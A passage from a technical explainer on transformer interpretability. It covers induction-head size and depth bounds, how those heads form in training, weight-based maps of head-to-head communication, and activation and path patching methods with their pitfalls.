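With one layer, the product of the number of heads, the dimension and the precision must therefore grow in proportion to the sequence length $n$. The argument doesn't hold for two layers, because the vector at Alice's second bit may already contain information from Bob's question mark, so she can no longer calculate her share alone. Sanford and colleagues note that two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision of order $\log n$ bits, provided the vocabulary is no larger than $n$.

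The theorem concerns how a one-layer model's size must grow with input length, and it excludes less than the paper's title suggests. Twelve heads with 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers give a product of 12,288, while GPT-2 takes at most 1,024 tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a one-layer model of that width at that length. The evidence that real one-layer models don't find such a solution comes from training experiments by Bietti and colleagues (2023), cited by Sanford and colleagues, who had trouble training one-layer models on the task but succeeded with two layers.

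### Matching more than one token

A match on one token is weak evidence of what comes next when the token is "the", because almost any noun can follow it. A $k$th-order induction head attends most strongly to positions whose $k$ preceding tokens match the last $k$ tokens of the text. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) studies how large a model must be to contain such a head.

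The obvious construction has two layers and uses $k$ heads in the first, each attending a different distance back. A deeper model needs only one head per layer, because each layer doubles the number of tokens that every position has information about, from two after the first layer to four after the second and eight after the third. Rajaraman and colleagues give the depth as $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$ layers, but this appears to leave out the last layer, which does the matching. For $k=1$ the formula gives one layer, although their construction for that case has two. For $k=10$ it gives four, which their lower bound rules out. Adding one layer to the formula makes it consistent with both results.

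Both constructions use attention only. With layer normalisation and MLP sublayers, three layers of one head each are enough for any $k$. The first head combines the preceding $k$ tokens into one vector by giving each a different weight, such as successive powers of two. Since every whole number has a unique binary form, different contexts give different vectors. The second head does the same for the context shifted by one place, and the third compares the two vectors.

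Without normalisation, the comparison can favour the wrong context. Take $k=2$, with weight 1 for the nearer token and 2 for the one before it. In a vocabulary of A and B, the context "B A" becomes $(1,2)$ and "B B" becomes $(0,3)$. If the context to match is "B A", its dot product is 5 with the correct context and 6 with the wrong one, so the head would attend to the wrong place. With all vectors scaled to unit length, the correct context scores 1 and the wrong one 0.89.

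*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) brings the depth down to two layers with one head each by giving the second head's job to the MLP sublayer. The first head packs the $k$ tokens before the current one, with weights $3, 9, \dots, 3^k$. The matching step also needs the packed context that ends with the current token. To get it, the MLP sublayer removes the oldest token from the vector and adds the current one:

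$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} 3^i e_{x_{n-i}} \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i e_{x_{n-i}} \;-\; 3^k e_{x_{n-k}} \;+\; e_{x_n},$$

where $e_x$ is a vector with a single 1 in the place for token $x$. The sublayer can identify the oldest token because its weight, $3^k$, is more than twice all the other weights combined, so a simple threshold isolates it.

| Components | Layers | Heads in the first layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
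| Attention only | 2 | $k$ | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| Attention only | $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$, or one more as argued above | 1 | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| With MLP sublayers and layer normalisation | 3 | 1 | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| With MLP sublayers and layer normalisation | 2 | 1 | *What One Cannot, Two Can* |

The shallow constructions use few heads, but they need on the order of $\log T + k$ bits of precision per parameter for a text of $T$ tokens, because the weights on different tokens range up to $3^k$. This is not a problem for $k=3$, but it is unrealistic for $k=100$.

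Rajaraman and colleagues also trained models on random sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous $k$. Two-layer models with one head per layer learned these up to $k=4$, and three-layer models learned them up to $k=8$, the largest value tried. Earlier work had suggested that the number of heads must grow with $k$. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this for two-layer attention-only models, but only by assuming that first-layer attention depends on position and not on the tokens. In a trained model, this assumption largely held for $k=1$, but it held less well for larger $k$, where the theorem matters most, because attention depended somewhat on the input.

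### Following a chain

Some tasks need several look-ups, each starting from the result of the last. In "B C A B A", the last A leads back to the earlier A, which is followed by B. That B leads back to the first B, which is followed by C, so two look-ups give C. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) call this the $k$-hop induction heads task, where $k$ is the number of look-ups. The ordinary induction task is the case $k=1$.

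A look-up of $k$ steps needs at most $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ layers. The number of layers doesn't have to grow in proportion to $k$ because every position can do its own look-up at the same time. Once each position has the result of one step, another layer can combine two results into a two-step look-up, the next can extend that to four steps, and so on. For $k=1$ the formula gives the two layers of an ordinary induction head.

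The matching lower bound rests on an unproved but widely used conjecture about distributed computing. Under this conjecture, many machines with small memories that exchange messages in rounds need on the order of $\log N$ rounds to decide whether a network of $N$ nodes forms one large cycle or two cycles of half the size. Sanford and colleagues prove that such machines can simulate a transformer of limited width with a constant number of rounds per layer. A transformer of limited width that followed long chains in far fewer than $\log k$ layers would therefore refute the conjecture. Their model of a transformer also lets each position apply any function to its own vector. This strengthens the lower bound but makes the construction less informative about real models, whose MLP sublayers are limited in size. The transformers they trained on the task did show the same depth threshold.

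### How induction heads form in training

None of these theorems shows that training will produce an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and found that these heads form abruptly. They defined an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raises that token's logit. Researchers can apply this definition to large models, where reading the mechanism from the weights is much harder.

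They also measured in-context learning, or how much better the model predicts late in a text than early on, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much in-context learning.

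As one would expect, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. Each head could mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

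$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. This gives the key the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. One-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. It is the best evidence in the paper that the missing predecessor is what holds one-layer models back.

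*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examines why the change is so sudden. It points out that presumably neither the previous-token head nor the induction head lowers the loss on its own. The paper used a task with randomly chosen labels and studied what causes the circuit to form by clamping, which means manipulating chosen activations throughout training. It identified three subcircuits that each develop smoothly, and it suggests that their interaction produces the apparent jump. The softmax alone can also make a steady change look sudden. In a text of 500 tokens with one match, raising the match score steadily from 3 to 9 increases the attention from 4 per cent to 94.

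*What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that gradient descent can reach an induction head for $k=1$, under strong assumptions. The researchers fix nearly all the weights at suitable values. They first train the numbers that decide how far back the first head looks, then freeze them and train the match strength. The loss approaches the optimum as sequences get longer. Because the researchers imposed this order, the proof doesn't show that an ordinary model learns the previous-token head first.

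### How much in-context learning do induction heads explain?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They meant a looser version of the algorithm, in which a head matches tokens that are only similar and copies something similar to what followed. Their evidence is strong for small attention-only models, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the measured in-context learning. They had no such ablations for their full-scale models and described that evidence as mainly correlational. They also suggested another explanation for the timing. Models may learn at this point to compose layers in general, so that induction heads and other mechanisms appear together.

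In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran ablations on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as accuracy on prompts with ten worked examples and a new question. For example, a prompt might list ten words with their opposites and then give an eleventh word.

They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task, inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much it helped the model answer correctly. The top 2 per cent of heads of each kind did not overlap in seven of the twelve models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. The two properties are still correlated, since a typical function-vector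 head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads (about 10 to 205 of the 1,024 in Pythia 6.9B) by replacing each one's output with its average. They then tested the models on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task. Accuracy fell most when they removed function-vector heads, less when they removed induction heads, and least when they removed random heads.

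They then repeated the experiment but spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had a similar effect.

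Yin and Steinhardt's selection method somewhat favours function-vector heads. They chose these heads for their effect on tasks with worked examples and chose induction heads for their attention on random tokens, so it isn't surprising that function-vector heads matter more for tasks with worked examples. But they used different tasks for choosing the heads and for testing them, which rules out the simplest form of this bias. The bias also doesn't explain why removing the remaining induction heads has so little effect in the larger models.

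The result is different on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which ability "in-context learning" refers to. Induction heads help a model use a long text to predict its next token, but the evidence is against the claim that they are mainly responsible for a larger model's ability to infer a task from examples.

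Induction heads may still matter for how that second ability develops. In the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them later, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They conjecture that learning induction first helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism. Removing heads from a finished model can't test this, so they propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

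## How much of the wiring can be read from the weights alone?

A trained model's weights fix which directions each head reads and writes, so in principle one could map the model's connections without running it on any text. Composition scores are the obvious tool for this, but in GPT-2 small they are very noisy. *Talking Heads*, by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, reports that pairs of heads known to work together don't reliably score higher than random pairs. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* describes the same problem in a smaller model, where the scores show the main connections but ablating heads shows them much more clearly.

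### Splitting a head into 64 channels

Merullo and colleagues suspected that heads communicate through only a few of the directions available to them. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a head's matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=0}^{63} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each piece has rank one. It reads the input's component along $v_i$ and writes a proportional amount of $u_i$. The singular value $s_i$ is the piece's strength, and the pieces are numbered from strongest to weakest. One can then compute a separate composition score for each piece.

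Scoring a head's pieces separately helps because the squared score of the whole head is the average of the pieces' squared scores, weighted by $s_i^2$. Suppose a head's 64 pieces are equally strong. If one has a score of 0.3 with some later head and the other 63 are at the chance level of 0.036, the whole head scores only 0.052, which almost hides the one strong connection.

The main test case was the sentence "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". The inhibition heads keep the name movers, which copy a name, from copying "John". Merullo and colleagues scored the pieces of four inhibition heads against the name mover 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9). In head 8.6, one piece scored five standard deviations above the average piece, and the other three heads were similar. Two pieces connected head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, to the inhibition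 heads. But no piece stood out between the previous-token head 4.11 and the induction head 5.5, so Merullo and colleagues found low-rank channels for Q- and V-composition but none for K-composition.

To test the channels, they set the singular value of one piece to zero, ran the model, and measured the inhibition score, the name mover's attention to the right name minus its attention to the wrong one. Removing the highest-scoring piece from a single head generally lowered the score by 7 to 14 per cent, except in head 7.3. Keeping only that piece in each inhibition head lowered the score from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only each head's strongest piece lowered it to 0.04, so the channel is not simply the direction in which a head writes most.

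They also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of one piece's output direction, bypassing the head's own attention. Multiples of one sign made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and multiples of the opposite sign made it avoid the second, whichever names they were. Pieces from unrelated heads did not have this effect. Swapping the signal between nearly identical prompts removed 97.5 per cent of the logit difference (the right name's score minus the wrong name's) and made the model give the other prompt's answer in 35 per cent of cases.

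With longer lists, three of these directions together indicate an item's position. When the model had to name the item missing from a repeated list, setting these directions to match the correct item's position raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64 to 86 per cent. This intervention requires knowing the answer, so it shows control over the mechanism but is not a way to improve the model. Beyond about nine items, the regions for different positions became too small and fragmented.

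These channels are real, but the researchers already knew which heads to examine. When they started from one piece of inhibition head 7.9, much of the name-completion circuit stood out by its scores. Their search for new connections was less successful, leading them to head 8.3, which attends to plausible continuations. For example, it attends from "eating" to "pork" but much less from "drinking" to "pork". Adding head 8.3's direction to the residual stream changed the name mover's attention only slightly and inconsistently.

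### Comparing only the subspaces

Yamagiwa and colleagues object to the composition score's weighting by singular values, which lets a few strong directions dominate. Their unweighted measure, the projection kernel, adds up the overlap between the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to and the one that another reads from:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i .$$

The first angle is the smallest between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If two subspaces share exactly ten dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel is 10. For random subspaces in GPT-2 small, the kernel averages $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

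The results on inhibition heads give this objection some support, since the pieces that mattered were not the strongest ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested it more broadly by labelling 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as types involved in name completion. They ranked all pairs of heads by each measure and used the area under the precision-recall curve to score how well the ranking picked out labelled heads. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one should score about 0.25, because a quarter of the heads have labels. Averaged over the three channels, the projection kernel scored 0.395 and the composition score 0.265, hardly better than chance. The kernel also averaged higher in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B.

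It did worse on V-composition, where two general-purpose similarity measures beat it in GPT-2 small. Only one of its top 20 V-composition pairs joined two labelled heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that some of these apparent errors could be real connections that name completion doesn't use.

Their diagram also showed that head 4.7 had a large overlap with many earlier and later heads. When they ran the model, they found that this head attends almost entirely to its own position. Its contribution is unclear, since the residual stream already carries information forward at each position.

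### A census of every pair

Wang (not the lead author of *Interpretability in the Wild*) keeps the singular values and applies the composition score to everything that reads from or writes to the residual stream, including single neurons. The "communication map" of GPT-2 small covers 633 million possible connections and takes 15 seconds to compute. Wang mapped seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The work is a single-author preprint from August 2026 with public code, but nobody appears to have replicated it yet.

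The chance level of $1/d$ for the squared score takes only a few lines to derive. Let $R$ be the matrix with which a component reads and $W$ the one with which another writes, and define

$$G = \frac{R^\top R}{\|R\|_F^2}, \qquad H = \frac{WW^\top}{\|W\|_F^2}, \qquad C^2 = \mathrm{tr}(GH).$$

Both $G$ and $H$ have trace 1. The average of $H$ over all rotations is the same in every direction, so it equals $I/d$, and the expected squared score is $\mathrm{tr}(G)/d = 1/d$. Wang also derives the variance, which, unlike the mean, depends on the singular values. Each pair's z-score is the number of standard deviations between its squared score and $1/d$. The table gives the share of head pairs at least two standard deviations above or below $1/d$.

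| Channel | GPT-2 small, above / below | Pythia-6.9B, above / below |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | 55% / 34% | 84% / 4% |
| Q-composition | 61% / 27% | 50% / 10% |
| V-composition | 25% / 65% | 31% / 50% |

In a randomly initialised GPT-2, only about 2 per cent of pairs score significantly above or below chance. Training clearly organises the weights, but even a small deviation can count as significant. If two heads in GPT-2 small spread their strength evenly over 64 dimensions, Wang's formula gives a standard deviation of only 2 per cent of the chance level, so a squared score 4 per cent above chance is significant. Real heads concentrate their strength more, which raises the standard deviation, but many deviations are still large. The median z-score of the above-chance K-composition pairs in GPT-2 small is 16. Even so, heads could score above chance simply because they all use the same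 directions, such as those of the token embeddings. Wang expects trained weights to lie far from the chance baseline and does not use it to select edges.

The below-chance pairs are more surprising. Their heads use subspaces that are closer to perpendicular than random subspaces would be, and these pairs make up at least half of the V-composition pairs in all seven models. Wang calls them avoidant and leaves open why they occur.

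Avoidance also develops later in training. At step 1,000 of 143,000, 61 per cent of K-composition pairs in Pythia-160m were above chance and none were below. By the end, 50 per cent were above and 27 per cent below. For V-composition, the share below chance rose from 7 to 63 per cent. The order was the same in Pythia-2.8B. A smaller study, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), found a similar pattern in K-composition between two layers, where the scores between heads that later became induction heads and unrelated first-layer heads dropped in later stages.

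Induction heads also appear in Pythia at around step 1,000. But when 61 per cent of all head pairs are above chance, counting them measures a general alignment of the heads and can't show when a particular circuit forms.

### 1,051 edges and one community

To pick out individual edges, Wang compares each head pair with others on the same channel and at the same distance in layers. A pair counts as an edge if its score is far above its group's median, with a threshold meant to keep false discoveries below 5 per cent. This selects 1,051 of the 28,512 possible head-to-head edges in GPT-2 small. The 5 per cent figure is only meaningful if most pairs in each group have no real connection. Even then, an unusual score doesn't show that the model uses an edge, so the threshold doesn't imply that the model uses 95 per cent of the selected edges.

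A standard clustering algorithm then divides the heads into five communities. One has 30 heads and includes the five strongest induction heads, which Wang identified separately by running the model on repeated random tokens. Each of these five has its highest K-composition score with the previous-token head 4.11. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does not replicate the map, but it offers some independent support from the Pythia models. In those models, heads that behave like induction heads have higher K-composition scores with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers do.

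Wang tested the community by ablating heads, which meant fixing each ablated head's output at its average. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and Wang measured in-context copying by how much lower the loss was on the second block than on the first. The results for GPT-2 small were as follows.

| Heads ablated | Number | Copying removed |
|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
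| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% |
| The other community heads | 24 | 13.5% |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% |
| Random heads from the same layers (median of five sets) | 30 | 1.9% |

Ablating the set of 30 heads was bound to reduce copying considerably, because the set contains the five main induction heads. The other 25 heads provide better evidence for the map, because ablating them removes 72.9 per cent of copying, while ablating comparable random sets removes at most 3.5 per cent. The clustering grouped these 25 with the induction heads without using any text, although Wang needed the behavioural test to know which of the five communities to ablate.

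The result is just as clear in GPT-2-medium, where ablating a community of 47 heads removes 93.4 per cent of copying and ablating random sets removes 2 per cent. It is harder to interpret in the other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads. Ablating it removes 97.1 per cent of copying, but ablating a random set with the same number of heads in each layer removes 90.5 per cent, because half of that set unavoidably comes from the community. Ablating random heads from outside the community removes only 2.9 per cent. In GPT-Neo-125M, ablating random sets removes between 63.5 and 97.1 per cent, so Wang does not count that model as evidence.

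### Deleting two dimensions

Wang also used the map to look for a small part of the residual stream that induction depends on. The method adds up the couplings of all heads, the embedding and the unembedding to find the ten directions they use most, then picks the two with the highest ratio of positional to token information. Deleting these two directions at every layer removed 82 to 96 per cent of in-context copying in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3 per cent.

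Wang calls this subspace "induction-critical", but deleting it also badly damages ordinary prediction. Loss on natural text rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the three GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the three Pythia models. An increase of 1.3 nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by almost 4, and 9.7 nats divides it by about 16,000. The measure of copying can't distinguish a model that has lost only the ability to copy from one that has broken down generally. For example, a model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have the same loss of 10.8 nats on both blocks, so it would appear to have lost all ability to copy.

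Wang points out that loss on the first block changes much less than loss on the second. This is a weak check, since the first block is random and even an intact model can't predict it. The evidence is stronger for GPT-2 small, where the deletion raises loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, compared with 7.0 for deleting the two main directions of the model's activations. In Pythia-2.8B, however, deleting the two main positional directions reduces copying slightly more than deleting Wang's pair does, and it harms performance on ordinary text less. The Pythia results also don't come from weights alone, because these models have no position matrix and Wang had to estimate one from their activations.

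### Possible channels and used ones

A head can have a high composition score and still have little effect when removed alone. Head 4.11 is the strongest K-composition writer into all five induction heads, yet removing it reduces copying by only 1.9 per cent. Removing the 24 other community heads reduces copying by 13.5 per cent, but removing all 25 reduces it by 72.9 per cent, far more than the sum. Some of these heads can probably replace one another, which the score for a single pair of heads cannot show. Wang says that the map shows potential connections, not which ones the model uses on a given input.

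For neurons, there is at least some weak evidence that the model uses the connections visible in its weights. GPT-2 small has 2,066 pairs of neurons in which the direction the earlier neuron writes and the direction the later one reads have a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value, where none are expected by chance. On natural text, the activations of these pairs have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But two neurons can also be correlated because both respond to the same earlier component.

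We also can't tell from a large weight between two neurons which feature passes between them, or whether any useful one does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* attributes this difficulty to superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A single neuron then contributes to several features, and which of them matters depends on the context. Parameter decomposition tries to get around this problem by splitting the weights into more meaningful units.

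*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* instead starts from the attention a model computes on a given text. If a head attends to a particular token, the method searches for the low-dimensional signals from earlier components that the head needed to attend there. This identifies a channel the model used, but only for that text.

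## How do interventions show which connections a model uses?

Researchers find out which connections a model uses for a task by running it on suitable prompts, changing something inside it and measuring how the answer changes. The simplest method, direct logit attribution, only does arithmetic on the activations from an unmodified run.

For the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", let $d = W_U[\text{are}] - W_U[\text{is}]$ be the difference between the unembedding vectors for "are" and "is". If component $c$ adds the vector $v_c$ to the residual stream at "cabinet", it directly contributes $v_c \cdot d$ to the logit difference. Apart from the scaling by the final layer normalisation, these contributions add up to the whole logit difference, so one run is enough to calculate the direct contribution of every head and MLP sublayer.

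Direct attribution leaves out a component's effects through later components. An inhibition head, for example, acts through the name movers, so it could score zero. The method is therefore better for shortlisting components than for drawing conclusions. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used it to cut the 384 heads of Pythia-410M to 192 before testing any of them by intervention.

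### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts, which removes what varies across the prompts and keeps what they share. Wang and colleagues used sentences about John and Mary in which one name always occurs twice, so averaging over those sentences would preserve the information that a name was repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, and did so separately for each sentence template to avoid mixing the outputs for subjects and verbs.

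An average can also be a value the component never produces. If a head writes +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and both are equally common, its mean output is 0, which represents neither. Resample ablation avoids this by inserting the component's actual output from a different prompt.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses the same operation with a carefully chosen pair of prompts, such as the clean prompt "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The first run uses the clean prompt and saves the activations. The second uses the corrupted prompt. The third uses the corrupted prompt again but replaces one component's activation with its saved clean value.

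Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" is 3.5 in the clean run, −0.5 in the corrupted run and 2.3 in the patched run. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.3 - (-0.5)}{3.5 - (-0.5)} = \frac{2.8}{4.0} = 70\%.$$

If one component restores 70 per cent, a later head that reads its output might still restore 60 per cent on its own. The scores therefore needn't add up to 100, and a score isn't the component's share of the computation. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several neighbouring MLP sublayers together typically gave a peak at least 20 per cent higher than the sum of their separate effects.

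To compare components, researchers repeat the third run for each one. In the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such interventions the gold standard for locating a behaviour, but note that a separate run for every intervention takes a lot of compute. In GPT-2 small, testing 144 heads at each of five token positions takes 720 runs for one pair of prompts. Gradient-based approximations need much less compute.

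### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input of every later component, so it measures the head's total effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two structures that this measurement doesn't distinguish. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the same signal.

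Path patching lets a change in one component, the sender, reach only a chosen receiver. In Wang and colleagues' procedure, for example, the sender could be an inhibition head and the receiver a name mover's query.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a changed prompt, and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output taken from the changed prompt. Freeze every other head at its original output, but recompute the MLP sublayers and layer normalisation. Record the query that the name mover would now compute.
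3. Run the original prompt once more, with the sender back to normal and no heads frozen. Insert only the recorded query into the name mover, and recompute everything that depends on it.

The effect of that connection is the change in the logit difference in the last run. Using the final residual stream as the receiver measures a head's direct effect on the logits.

A "direct" connection here is one that doesn't pass through any other attention head, because those heads are frozen. The change can still pass through the MLP sublayers, which are recomputed, so the connection is broader than a single one of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small's graph. Isolating a single edge would mean freezing the MLP sublayers as well.

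Direct and total effects can differ a great deal. Some models have backup heads, which take over when another head is disrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that later components made up for about 70 per cent of what a disrupted component had contributed. At that rate, removing a head that directly adds 1 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.3. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) traces this way of separating effects to Judea Pearl's work on causal mediation, which divides a cause's effect among the paths that carry it.

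Researchers now apply path patching to much larger models than GPT-2 small. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B a description of what seven boxes contain, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and asked what was in one of the boxes. Working backwards from the output, they found four groups of heads that pass on information about the right object's position in the text.

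The researchers also found that knowing which heads are in a circuit reveals little about what those heads do. The earliest group of heads for objects in the opening description shared few heads with the earliest group for objects added later. But when they patched activations from one circuit into the other, one group at a time, accuracy was highest for the earliest group, which suggests that the two sets of heads do a similar job.

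### What the corrupted prompt holds constant

Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts. "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet" differ only in the number of the subject. A head that recognises "on the cabinet" as a prepositional phrase produces nearly the same output on both, so patching it has almost no effect, even if the model couldn't predict the correct verb without it.

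Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version shows where it tracks the language. The choice of prompt to patch from also matters within one task. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name in sentences about John and Mary, patching missed most of GPT-2 small's three main name movers. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every variant of the method found all three.

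Some earlier work added random noise to the embeddings of the important words instead of replacing the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". With noise, the effect of the MLP sublayers had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as with word replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training. In GPT-2 small, restoring the inhibition heads' values recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap but only about half of it after noise, so noise had evidently disrupted more than the information about names. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and don't claim that the noise results are false, but they recommend replacing words wherever possible.

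### Restoring is not the reverse of corrupting

Inserting a component's clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while inserting its corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with a component C that depends on A and B.

| How C depends on A and B | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
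|---|---|---|
| C needs both (AND) | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
| C needs only one (OR) | Behaviour returns | No effect |

Restoring components one at a time misses two components when the model needs both (an AND structure), because restoring either one alone doesn't recover the behavior. Corrupting components one at a time misses them when either is enough (an OR structure), as with a head and its backup, because the intact one still produces the behavior.

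Heimersheim and Nanda also work through an invented AND circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the head alone doesn't help, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because the neuron's clean value already reflects both words. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the behaviour. Corrupting components one at a time therefore identifies the whole chain, whereas restoring them one at a time identifies only a point through which all the necessary information passes.

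Li and colleagues measure separately how much of an effect is removed by ablating attention heads and how much is recovered by patching them. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and the number of Bs shifts the model's preference between two arbitrary answer words. When the Bs came first, ablating a single head removed 91 per cent of this shift, and patching that head gave a recovery score of 97 per cent. When the Cs came first, the scores were only 66 per cent for removal and 76 per cent for recovery, even with twelve heads. They use "necessity" and "sufficiency" only for the results of these tests. All the other components keep running during the patch, so high recovery doesn't show that the chosen heads could produce the shift alone.

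### What the metric can hide

Some heads consistently lower the logit of the right answer, and measuring patching effects by probability can miss them. Head 11.10 in GPT-2 small is one example. In one of Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of at least 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, so it went undetected. They did detect it using the logit difference, which has no such floor.

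Probabilities also distort the size of an effect. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.1 per cent to 0.7 per cent if it starts low, but from 20 per cent to 65 per cent if it starts higher. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer the logit difference between two answers, which changes roughly linearly with what a component writes to the residual stream and stays the same when a component raises both logits equally.

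The logit difference can also mislead, because damage to the model can look like restored behaviour. In the worked example, the corrupted run favours "is" by 0.5. A patch that damaged the model so badly that it no longer preferred either verb would move the difference from −0.5 to 0 and appear to restore 12.5 per cent of the behaviour. Checking the two logits separately helps to catch this. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all tokens before and after the patch. It registers both harmful and helpful changes, but also changes unrelated to the task.

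### Three criteria for a whole circuit

To test a proposed circuit, researchers intervene on many components at once. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference over the task's prompts. $F(C)$ is the value with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with the set of components $K$ ablated too. Wang and colleagues define three criteria and illustrate them with a model that has two identical routes to the answer, $C_1$ and $C_2$. Suppose either route alone gives a logit difference of 3.5, ablating both gives 0, and a route fails if it loses any component.

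| Criterion | Requirement | Two-route example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C)\rvert$ is small | $C_1$ alone: $\lvert 3.5 - 3.5\rvert = 0$, so it passes |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\rvert$ is small for every $K \subseteq C$ | $C_1$ alone, with $K = C_1$: $\lvert 0 - 3.5\rvert = 3.5$, so it fails |
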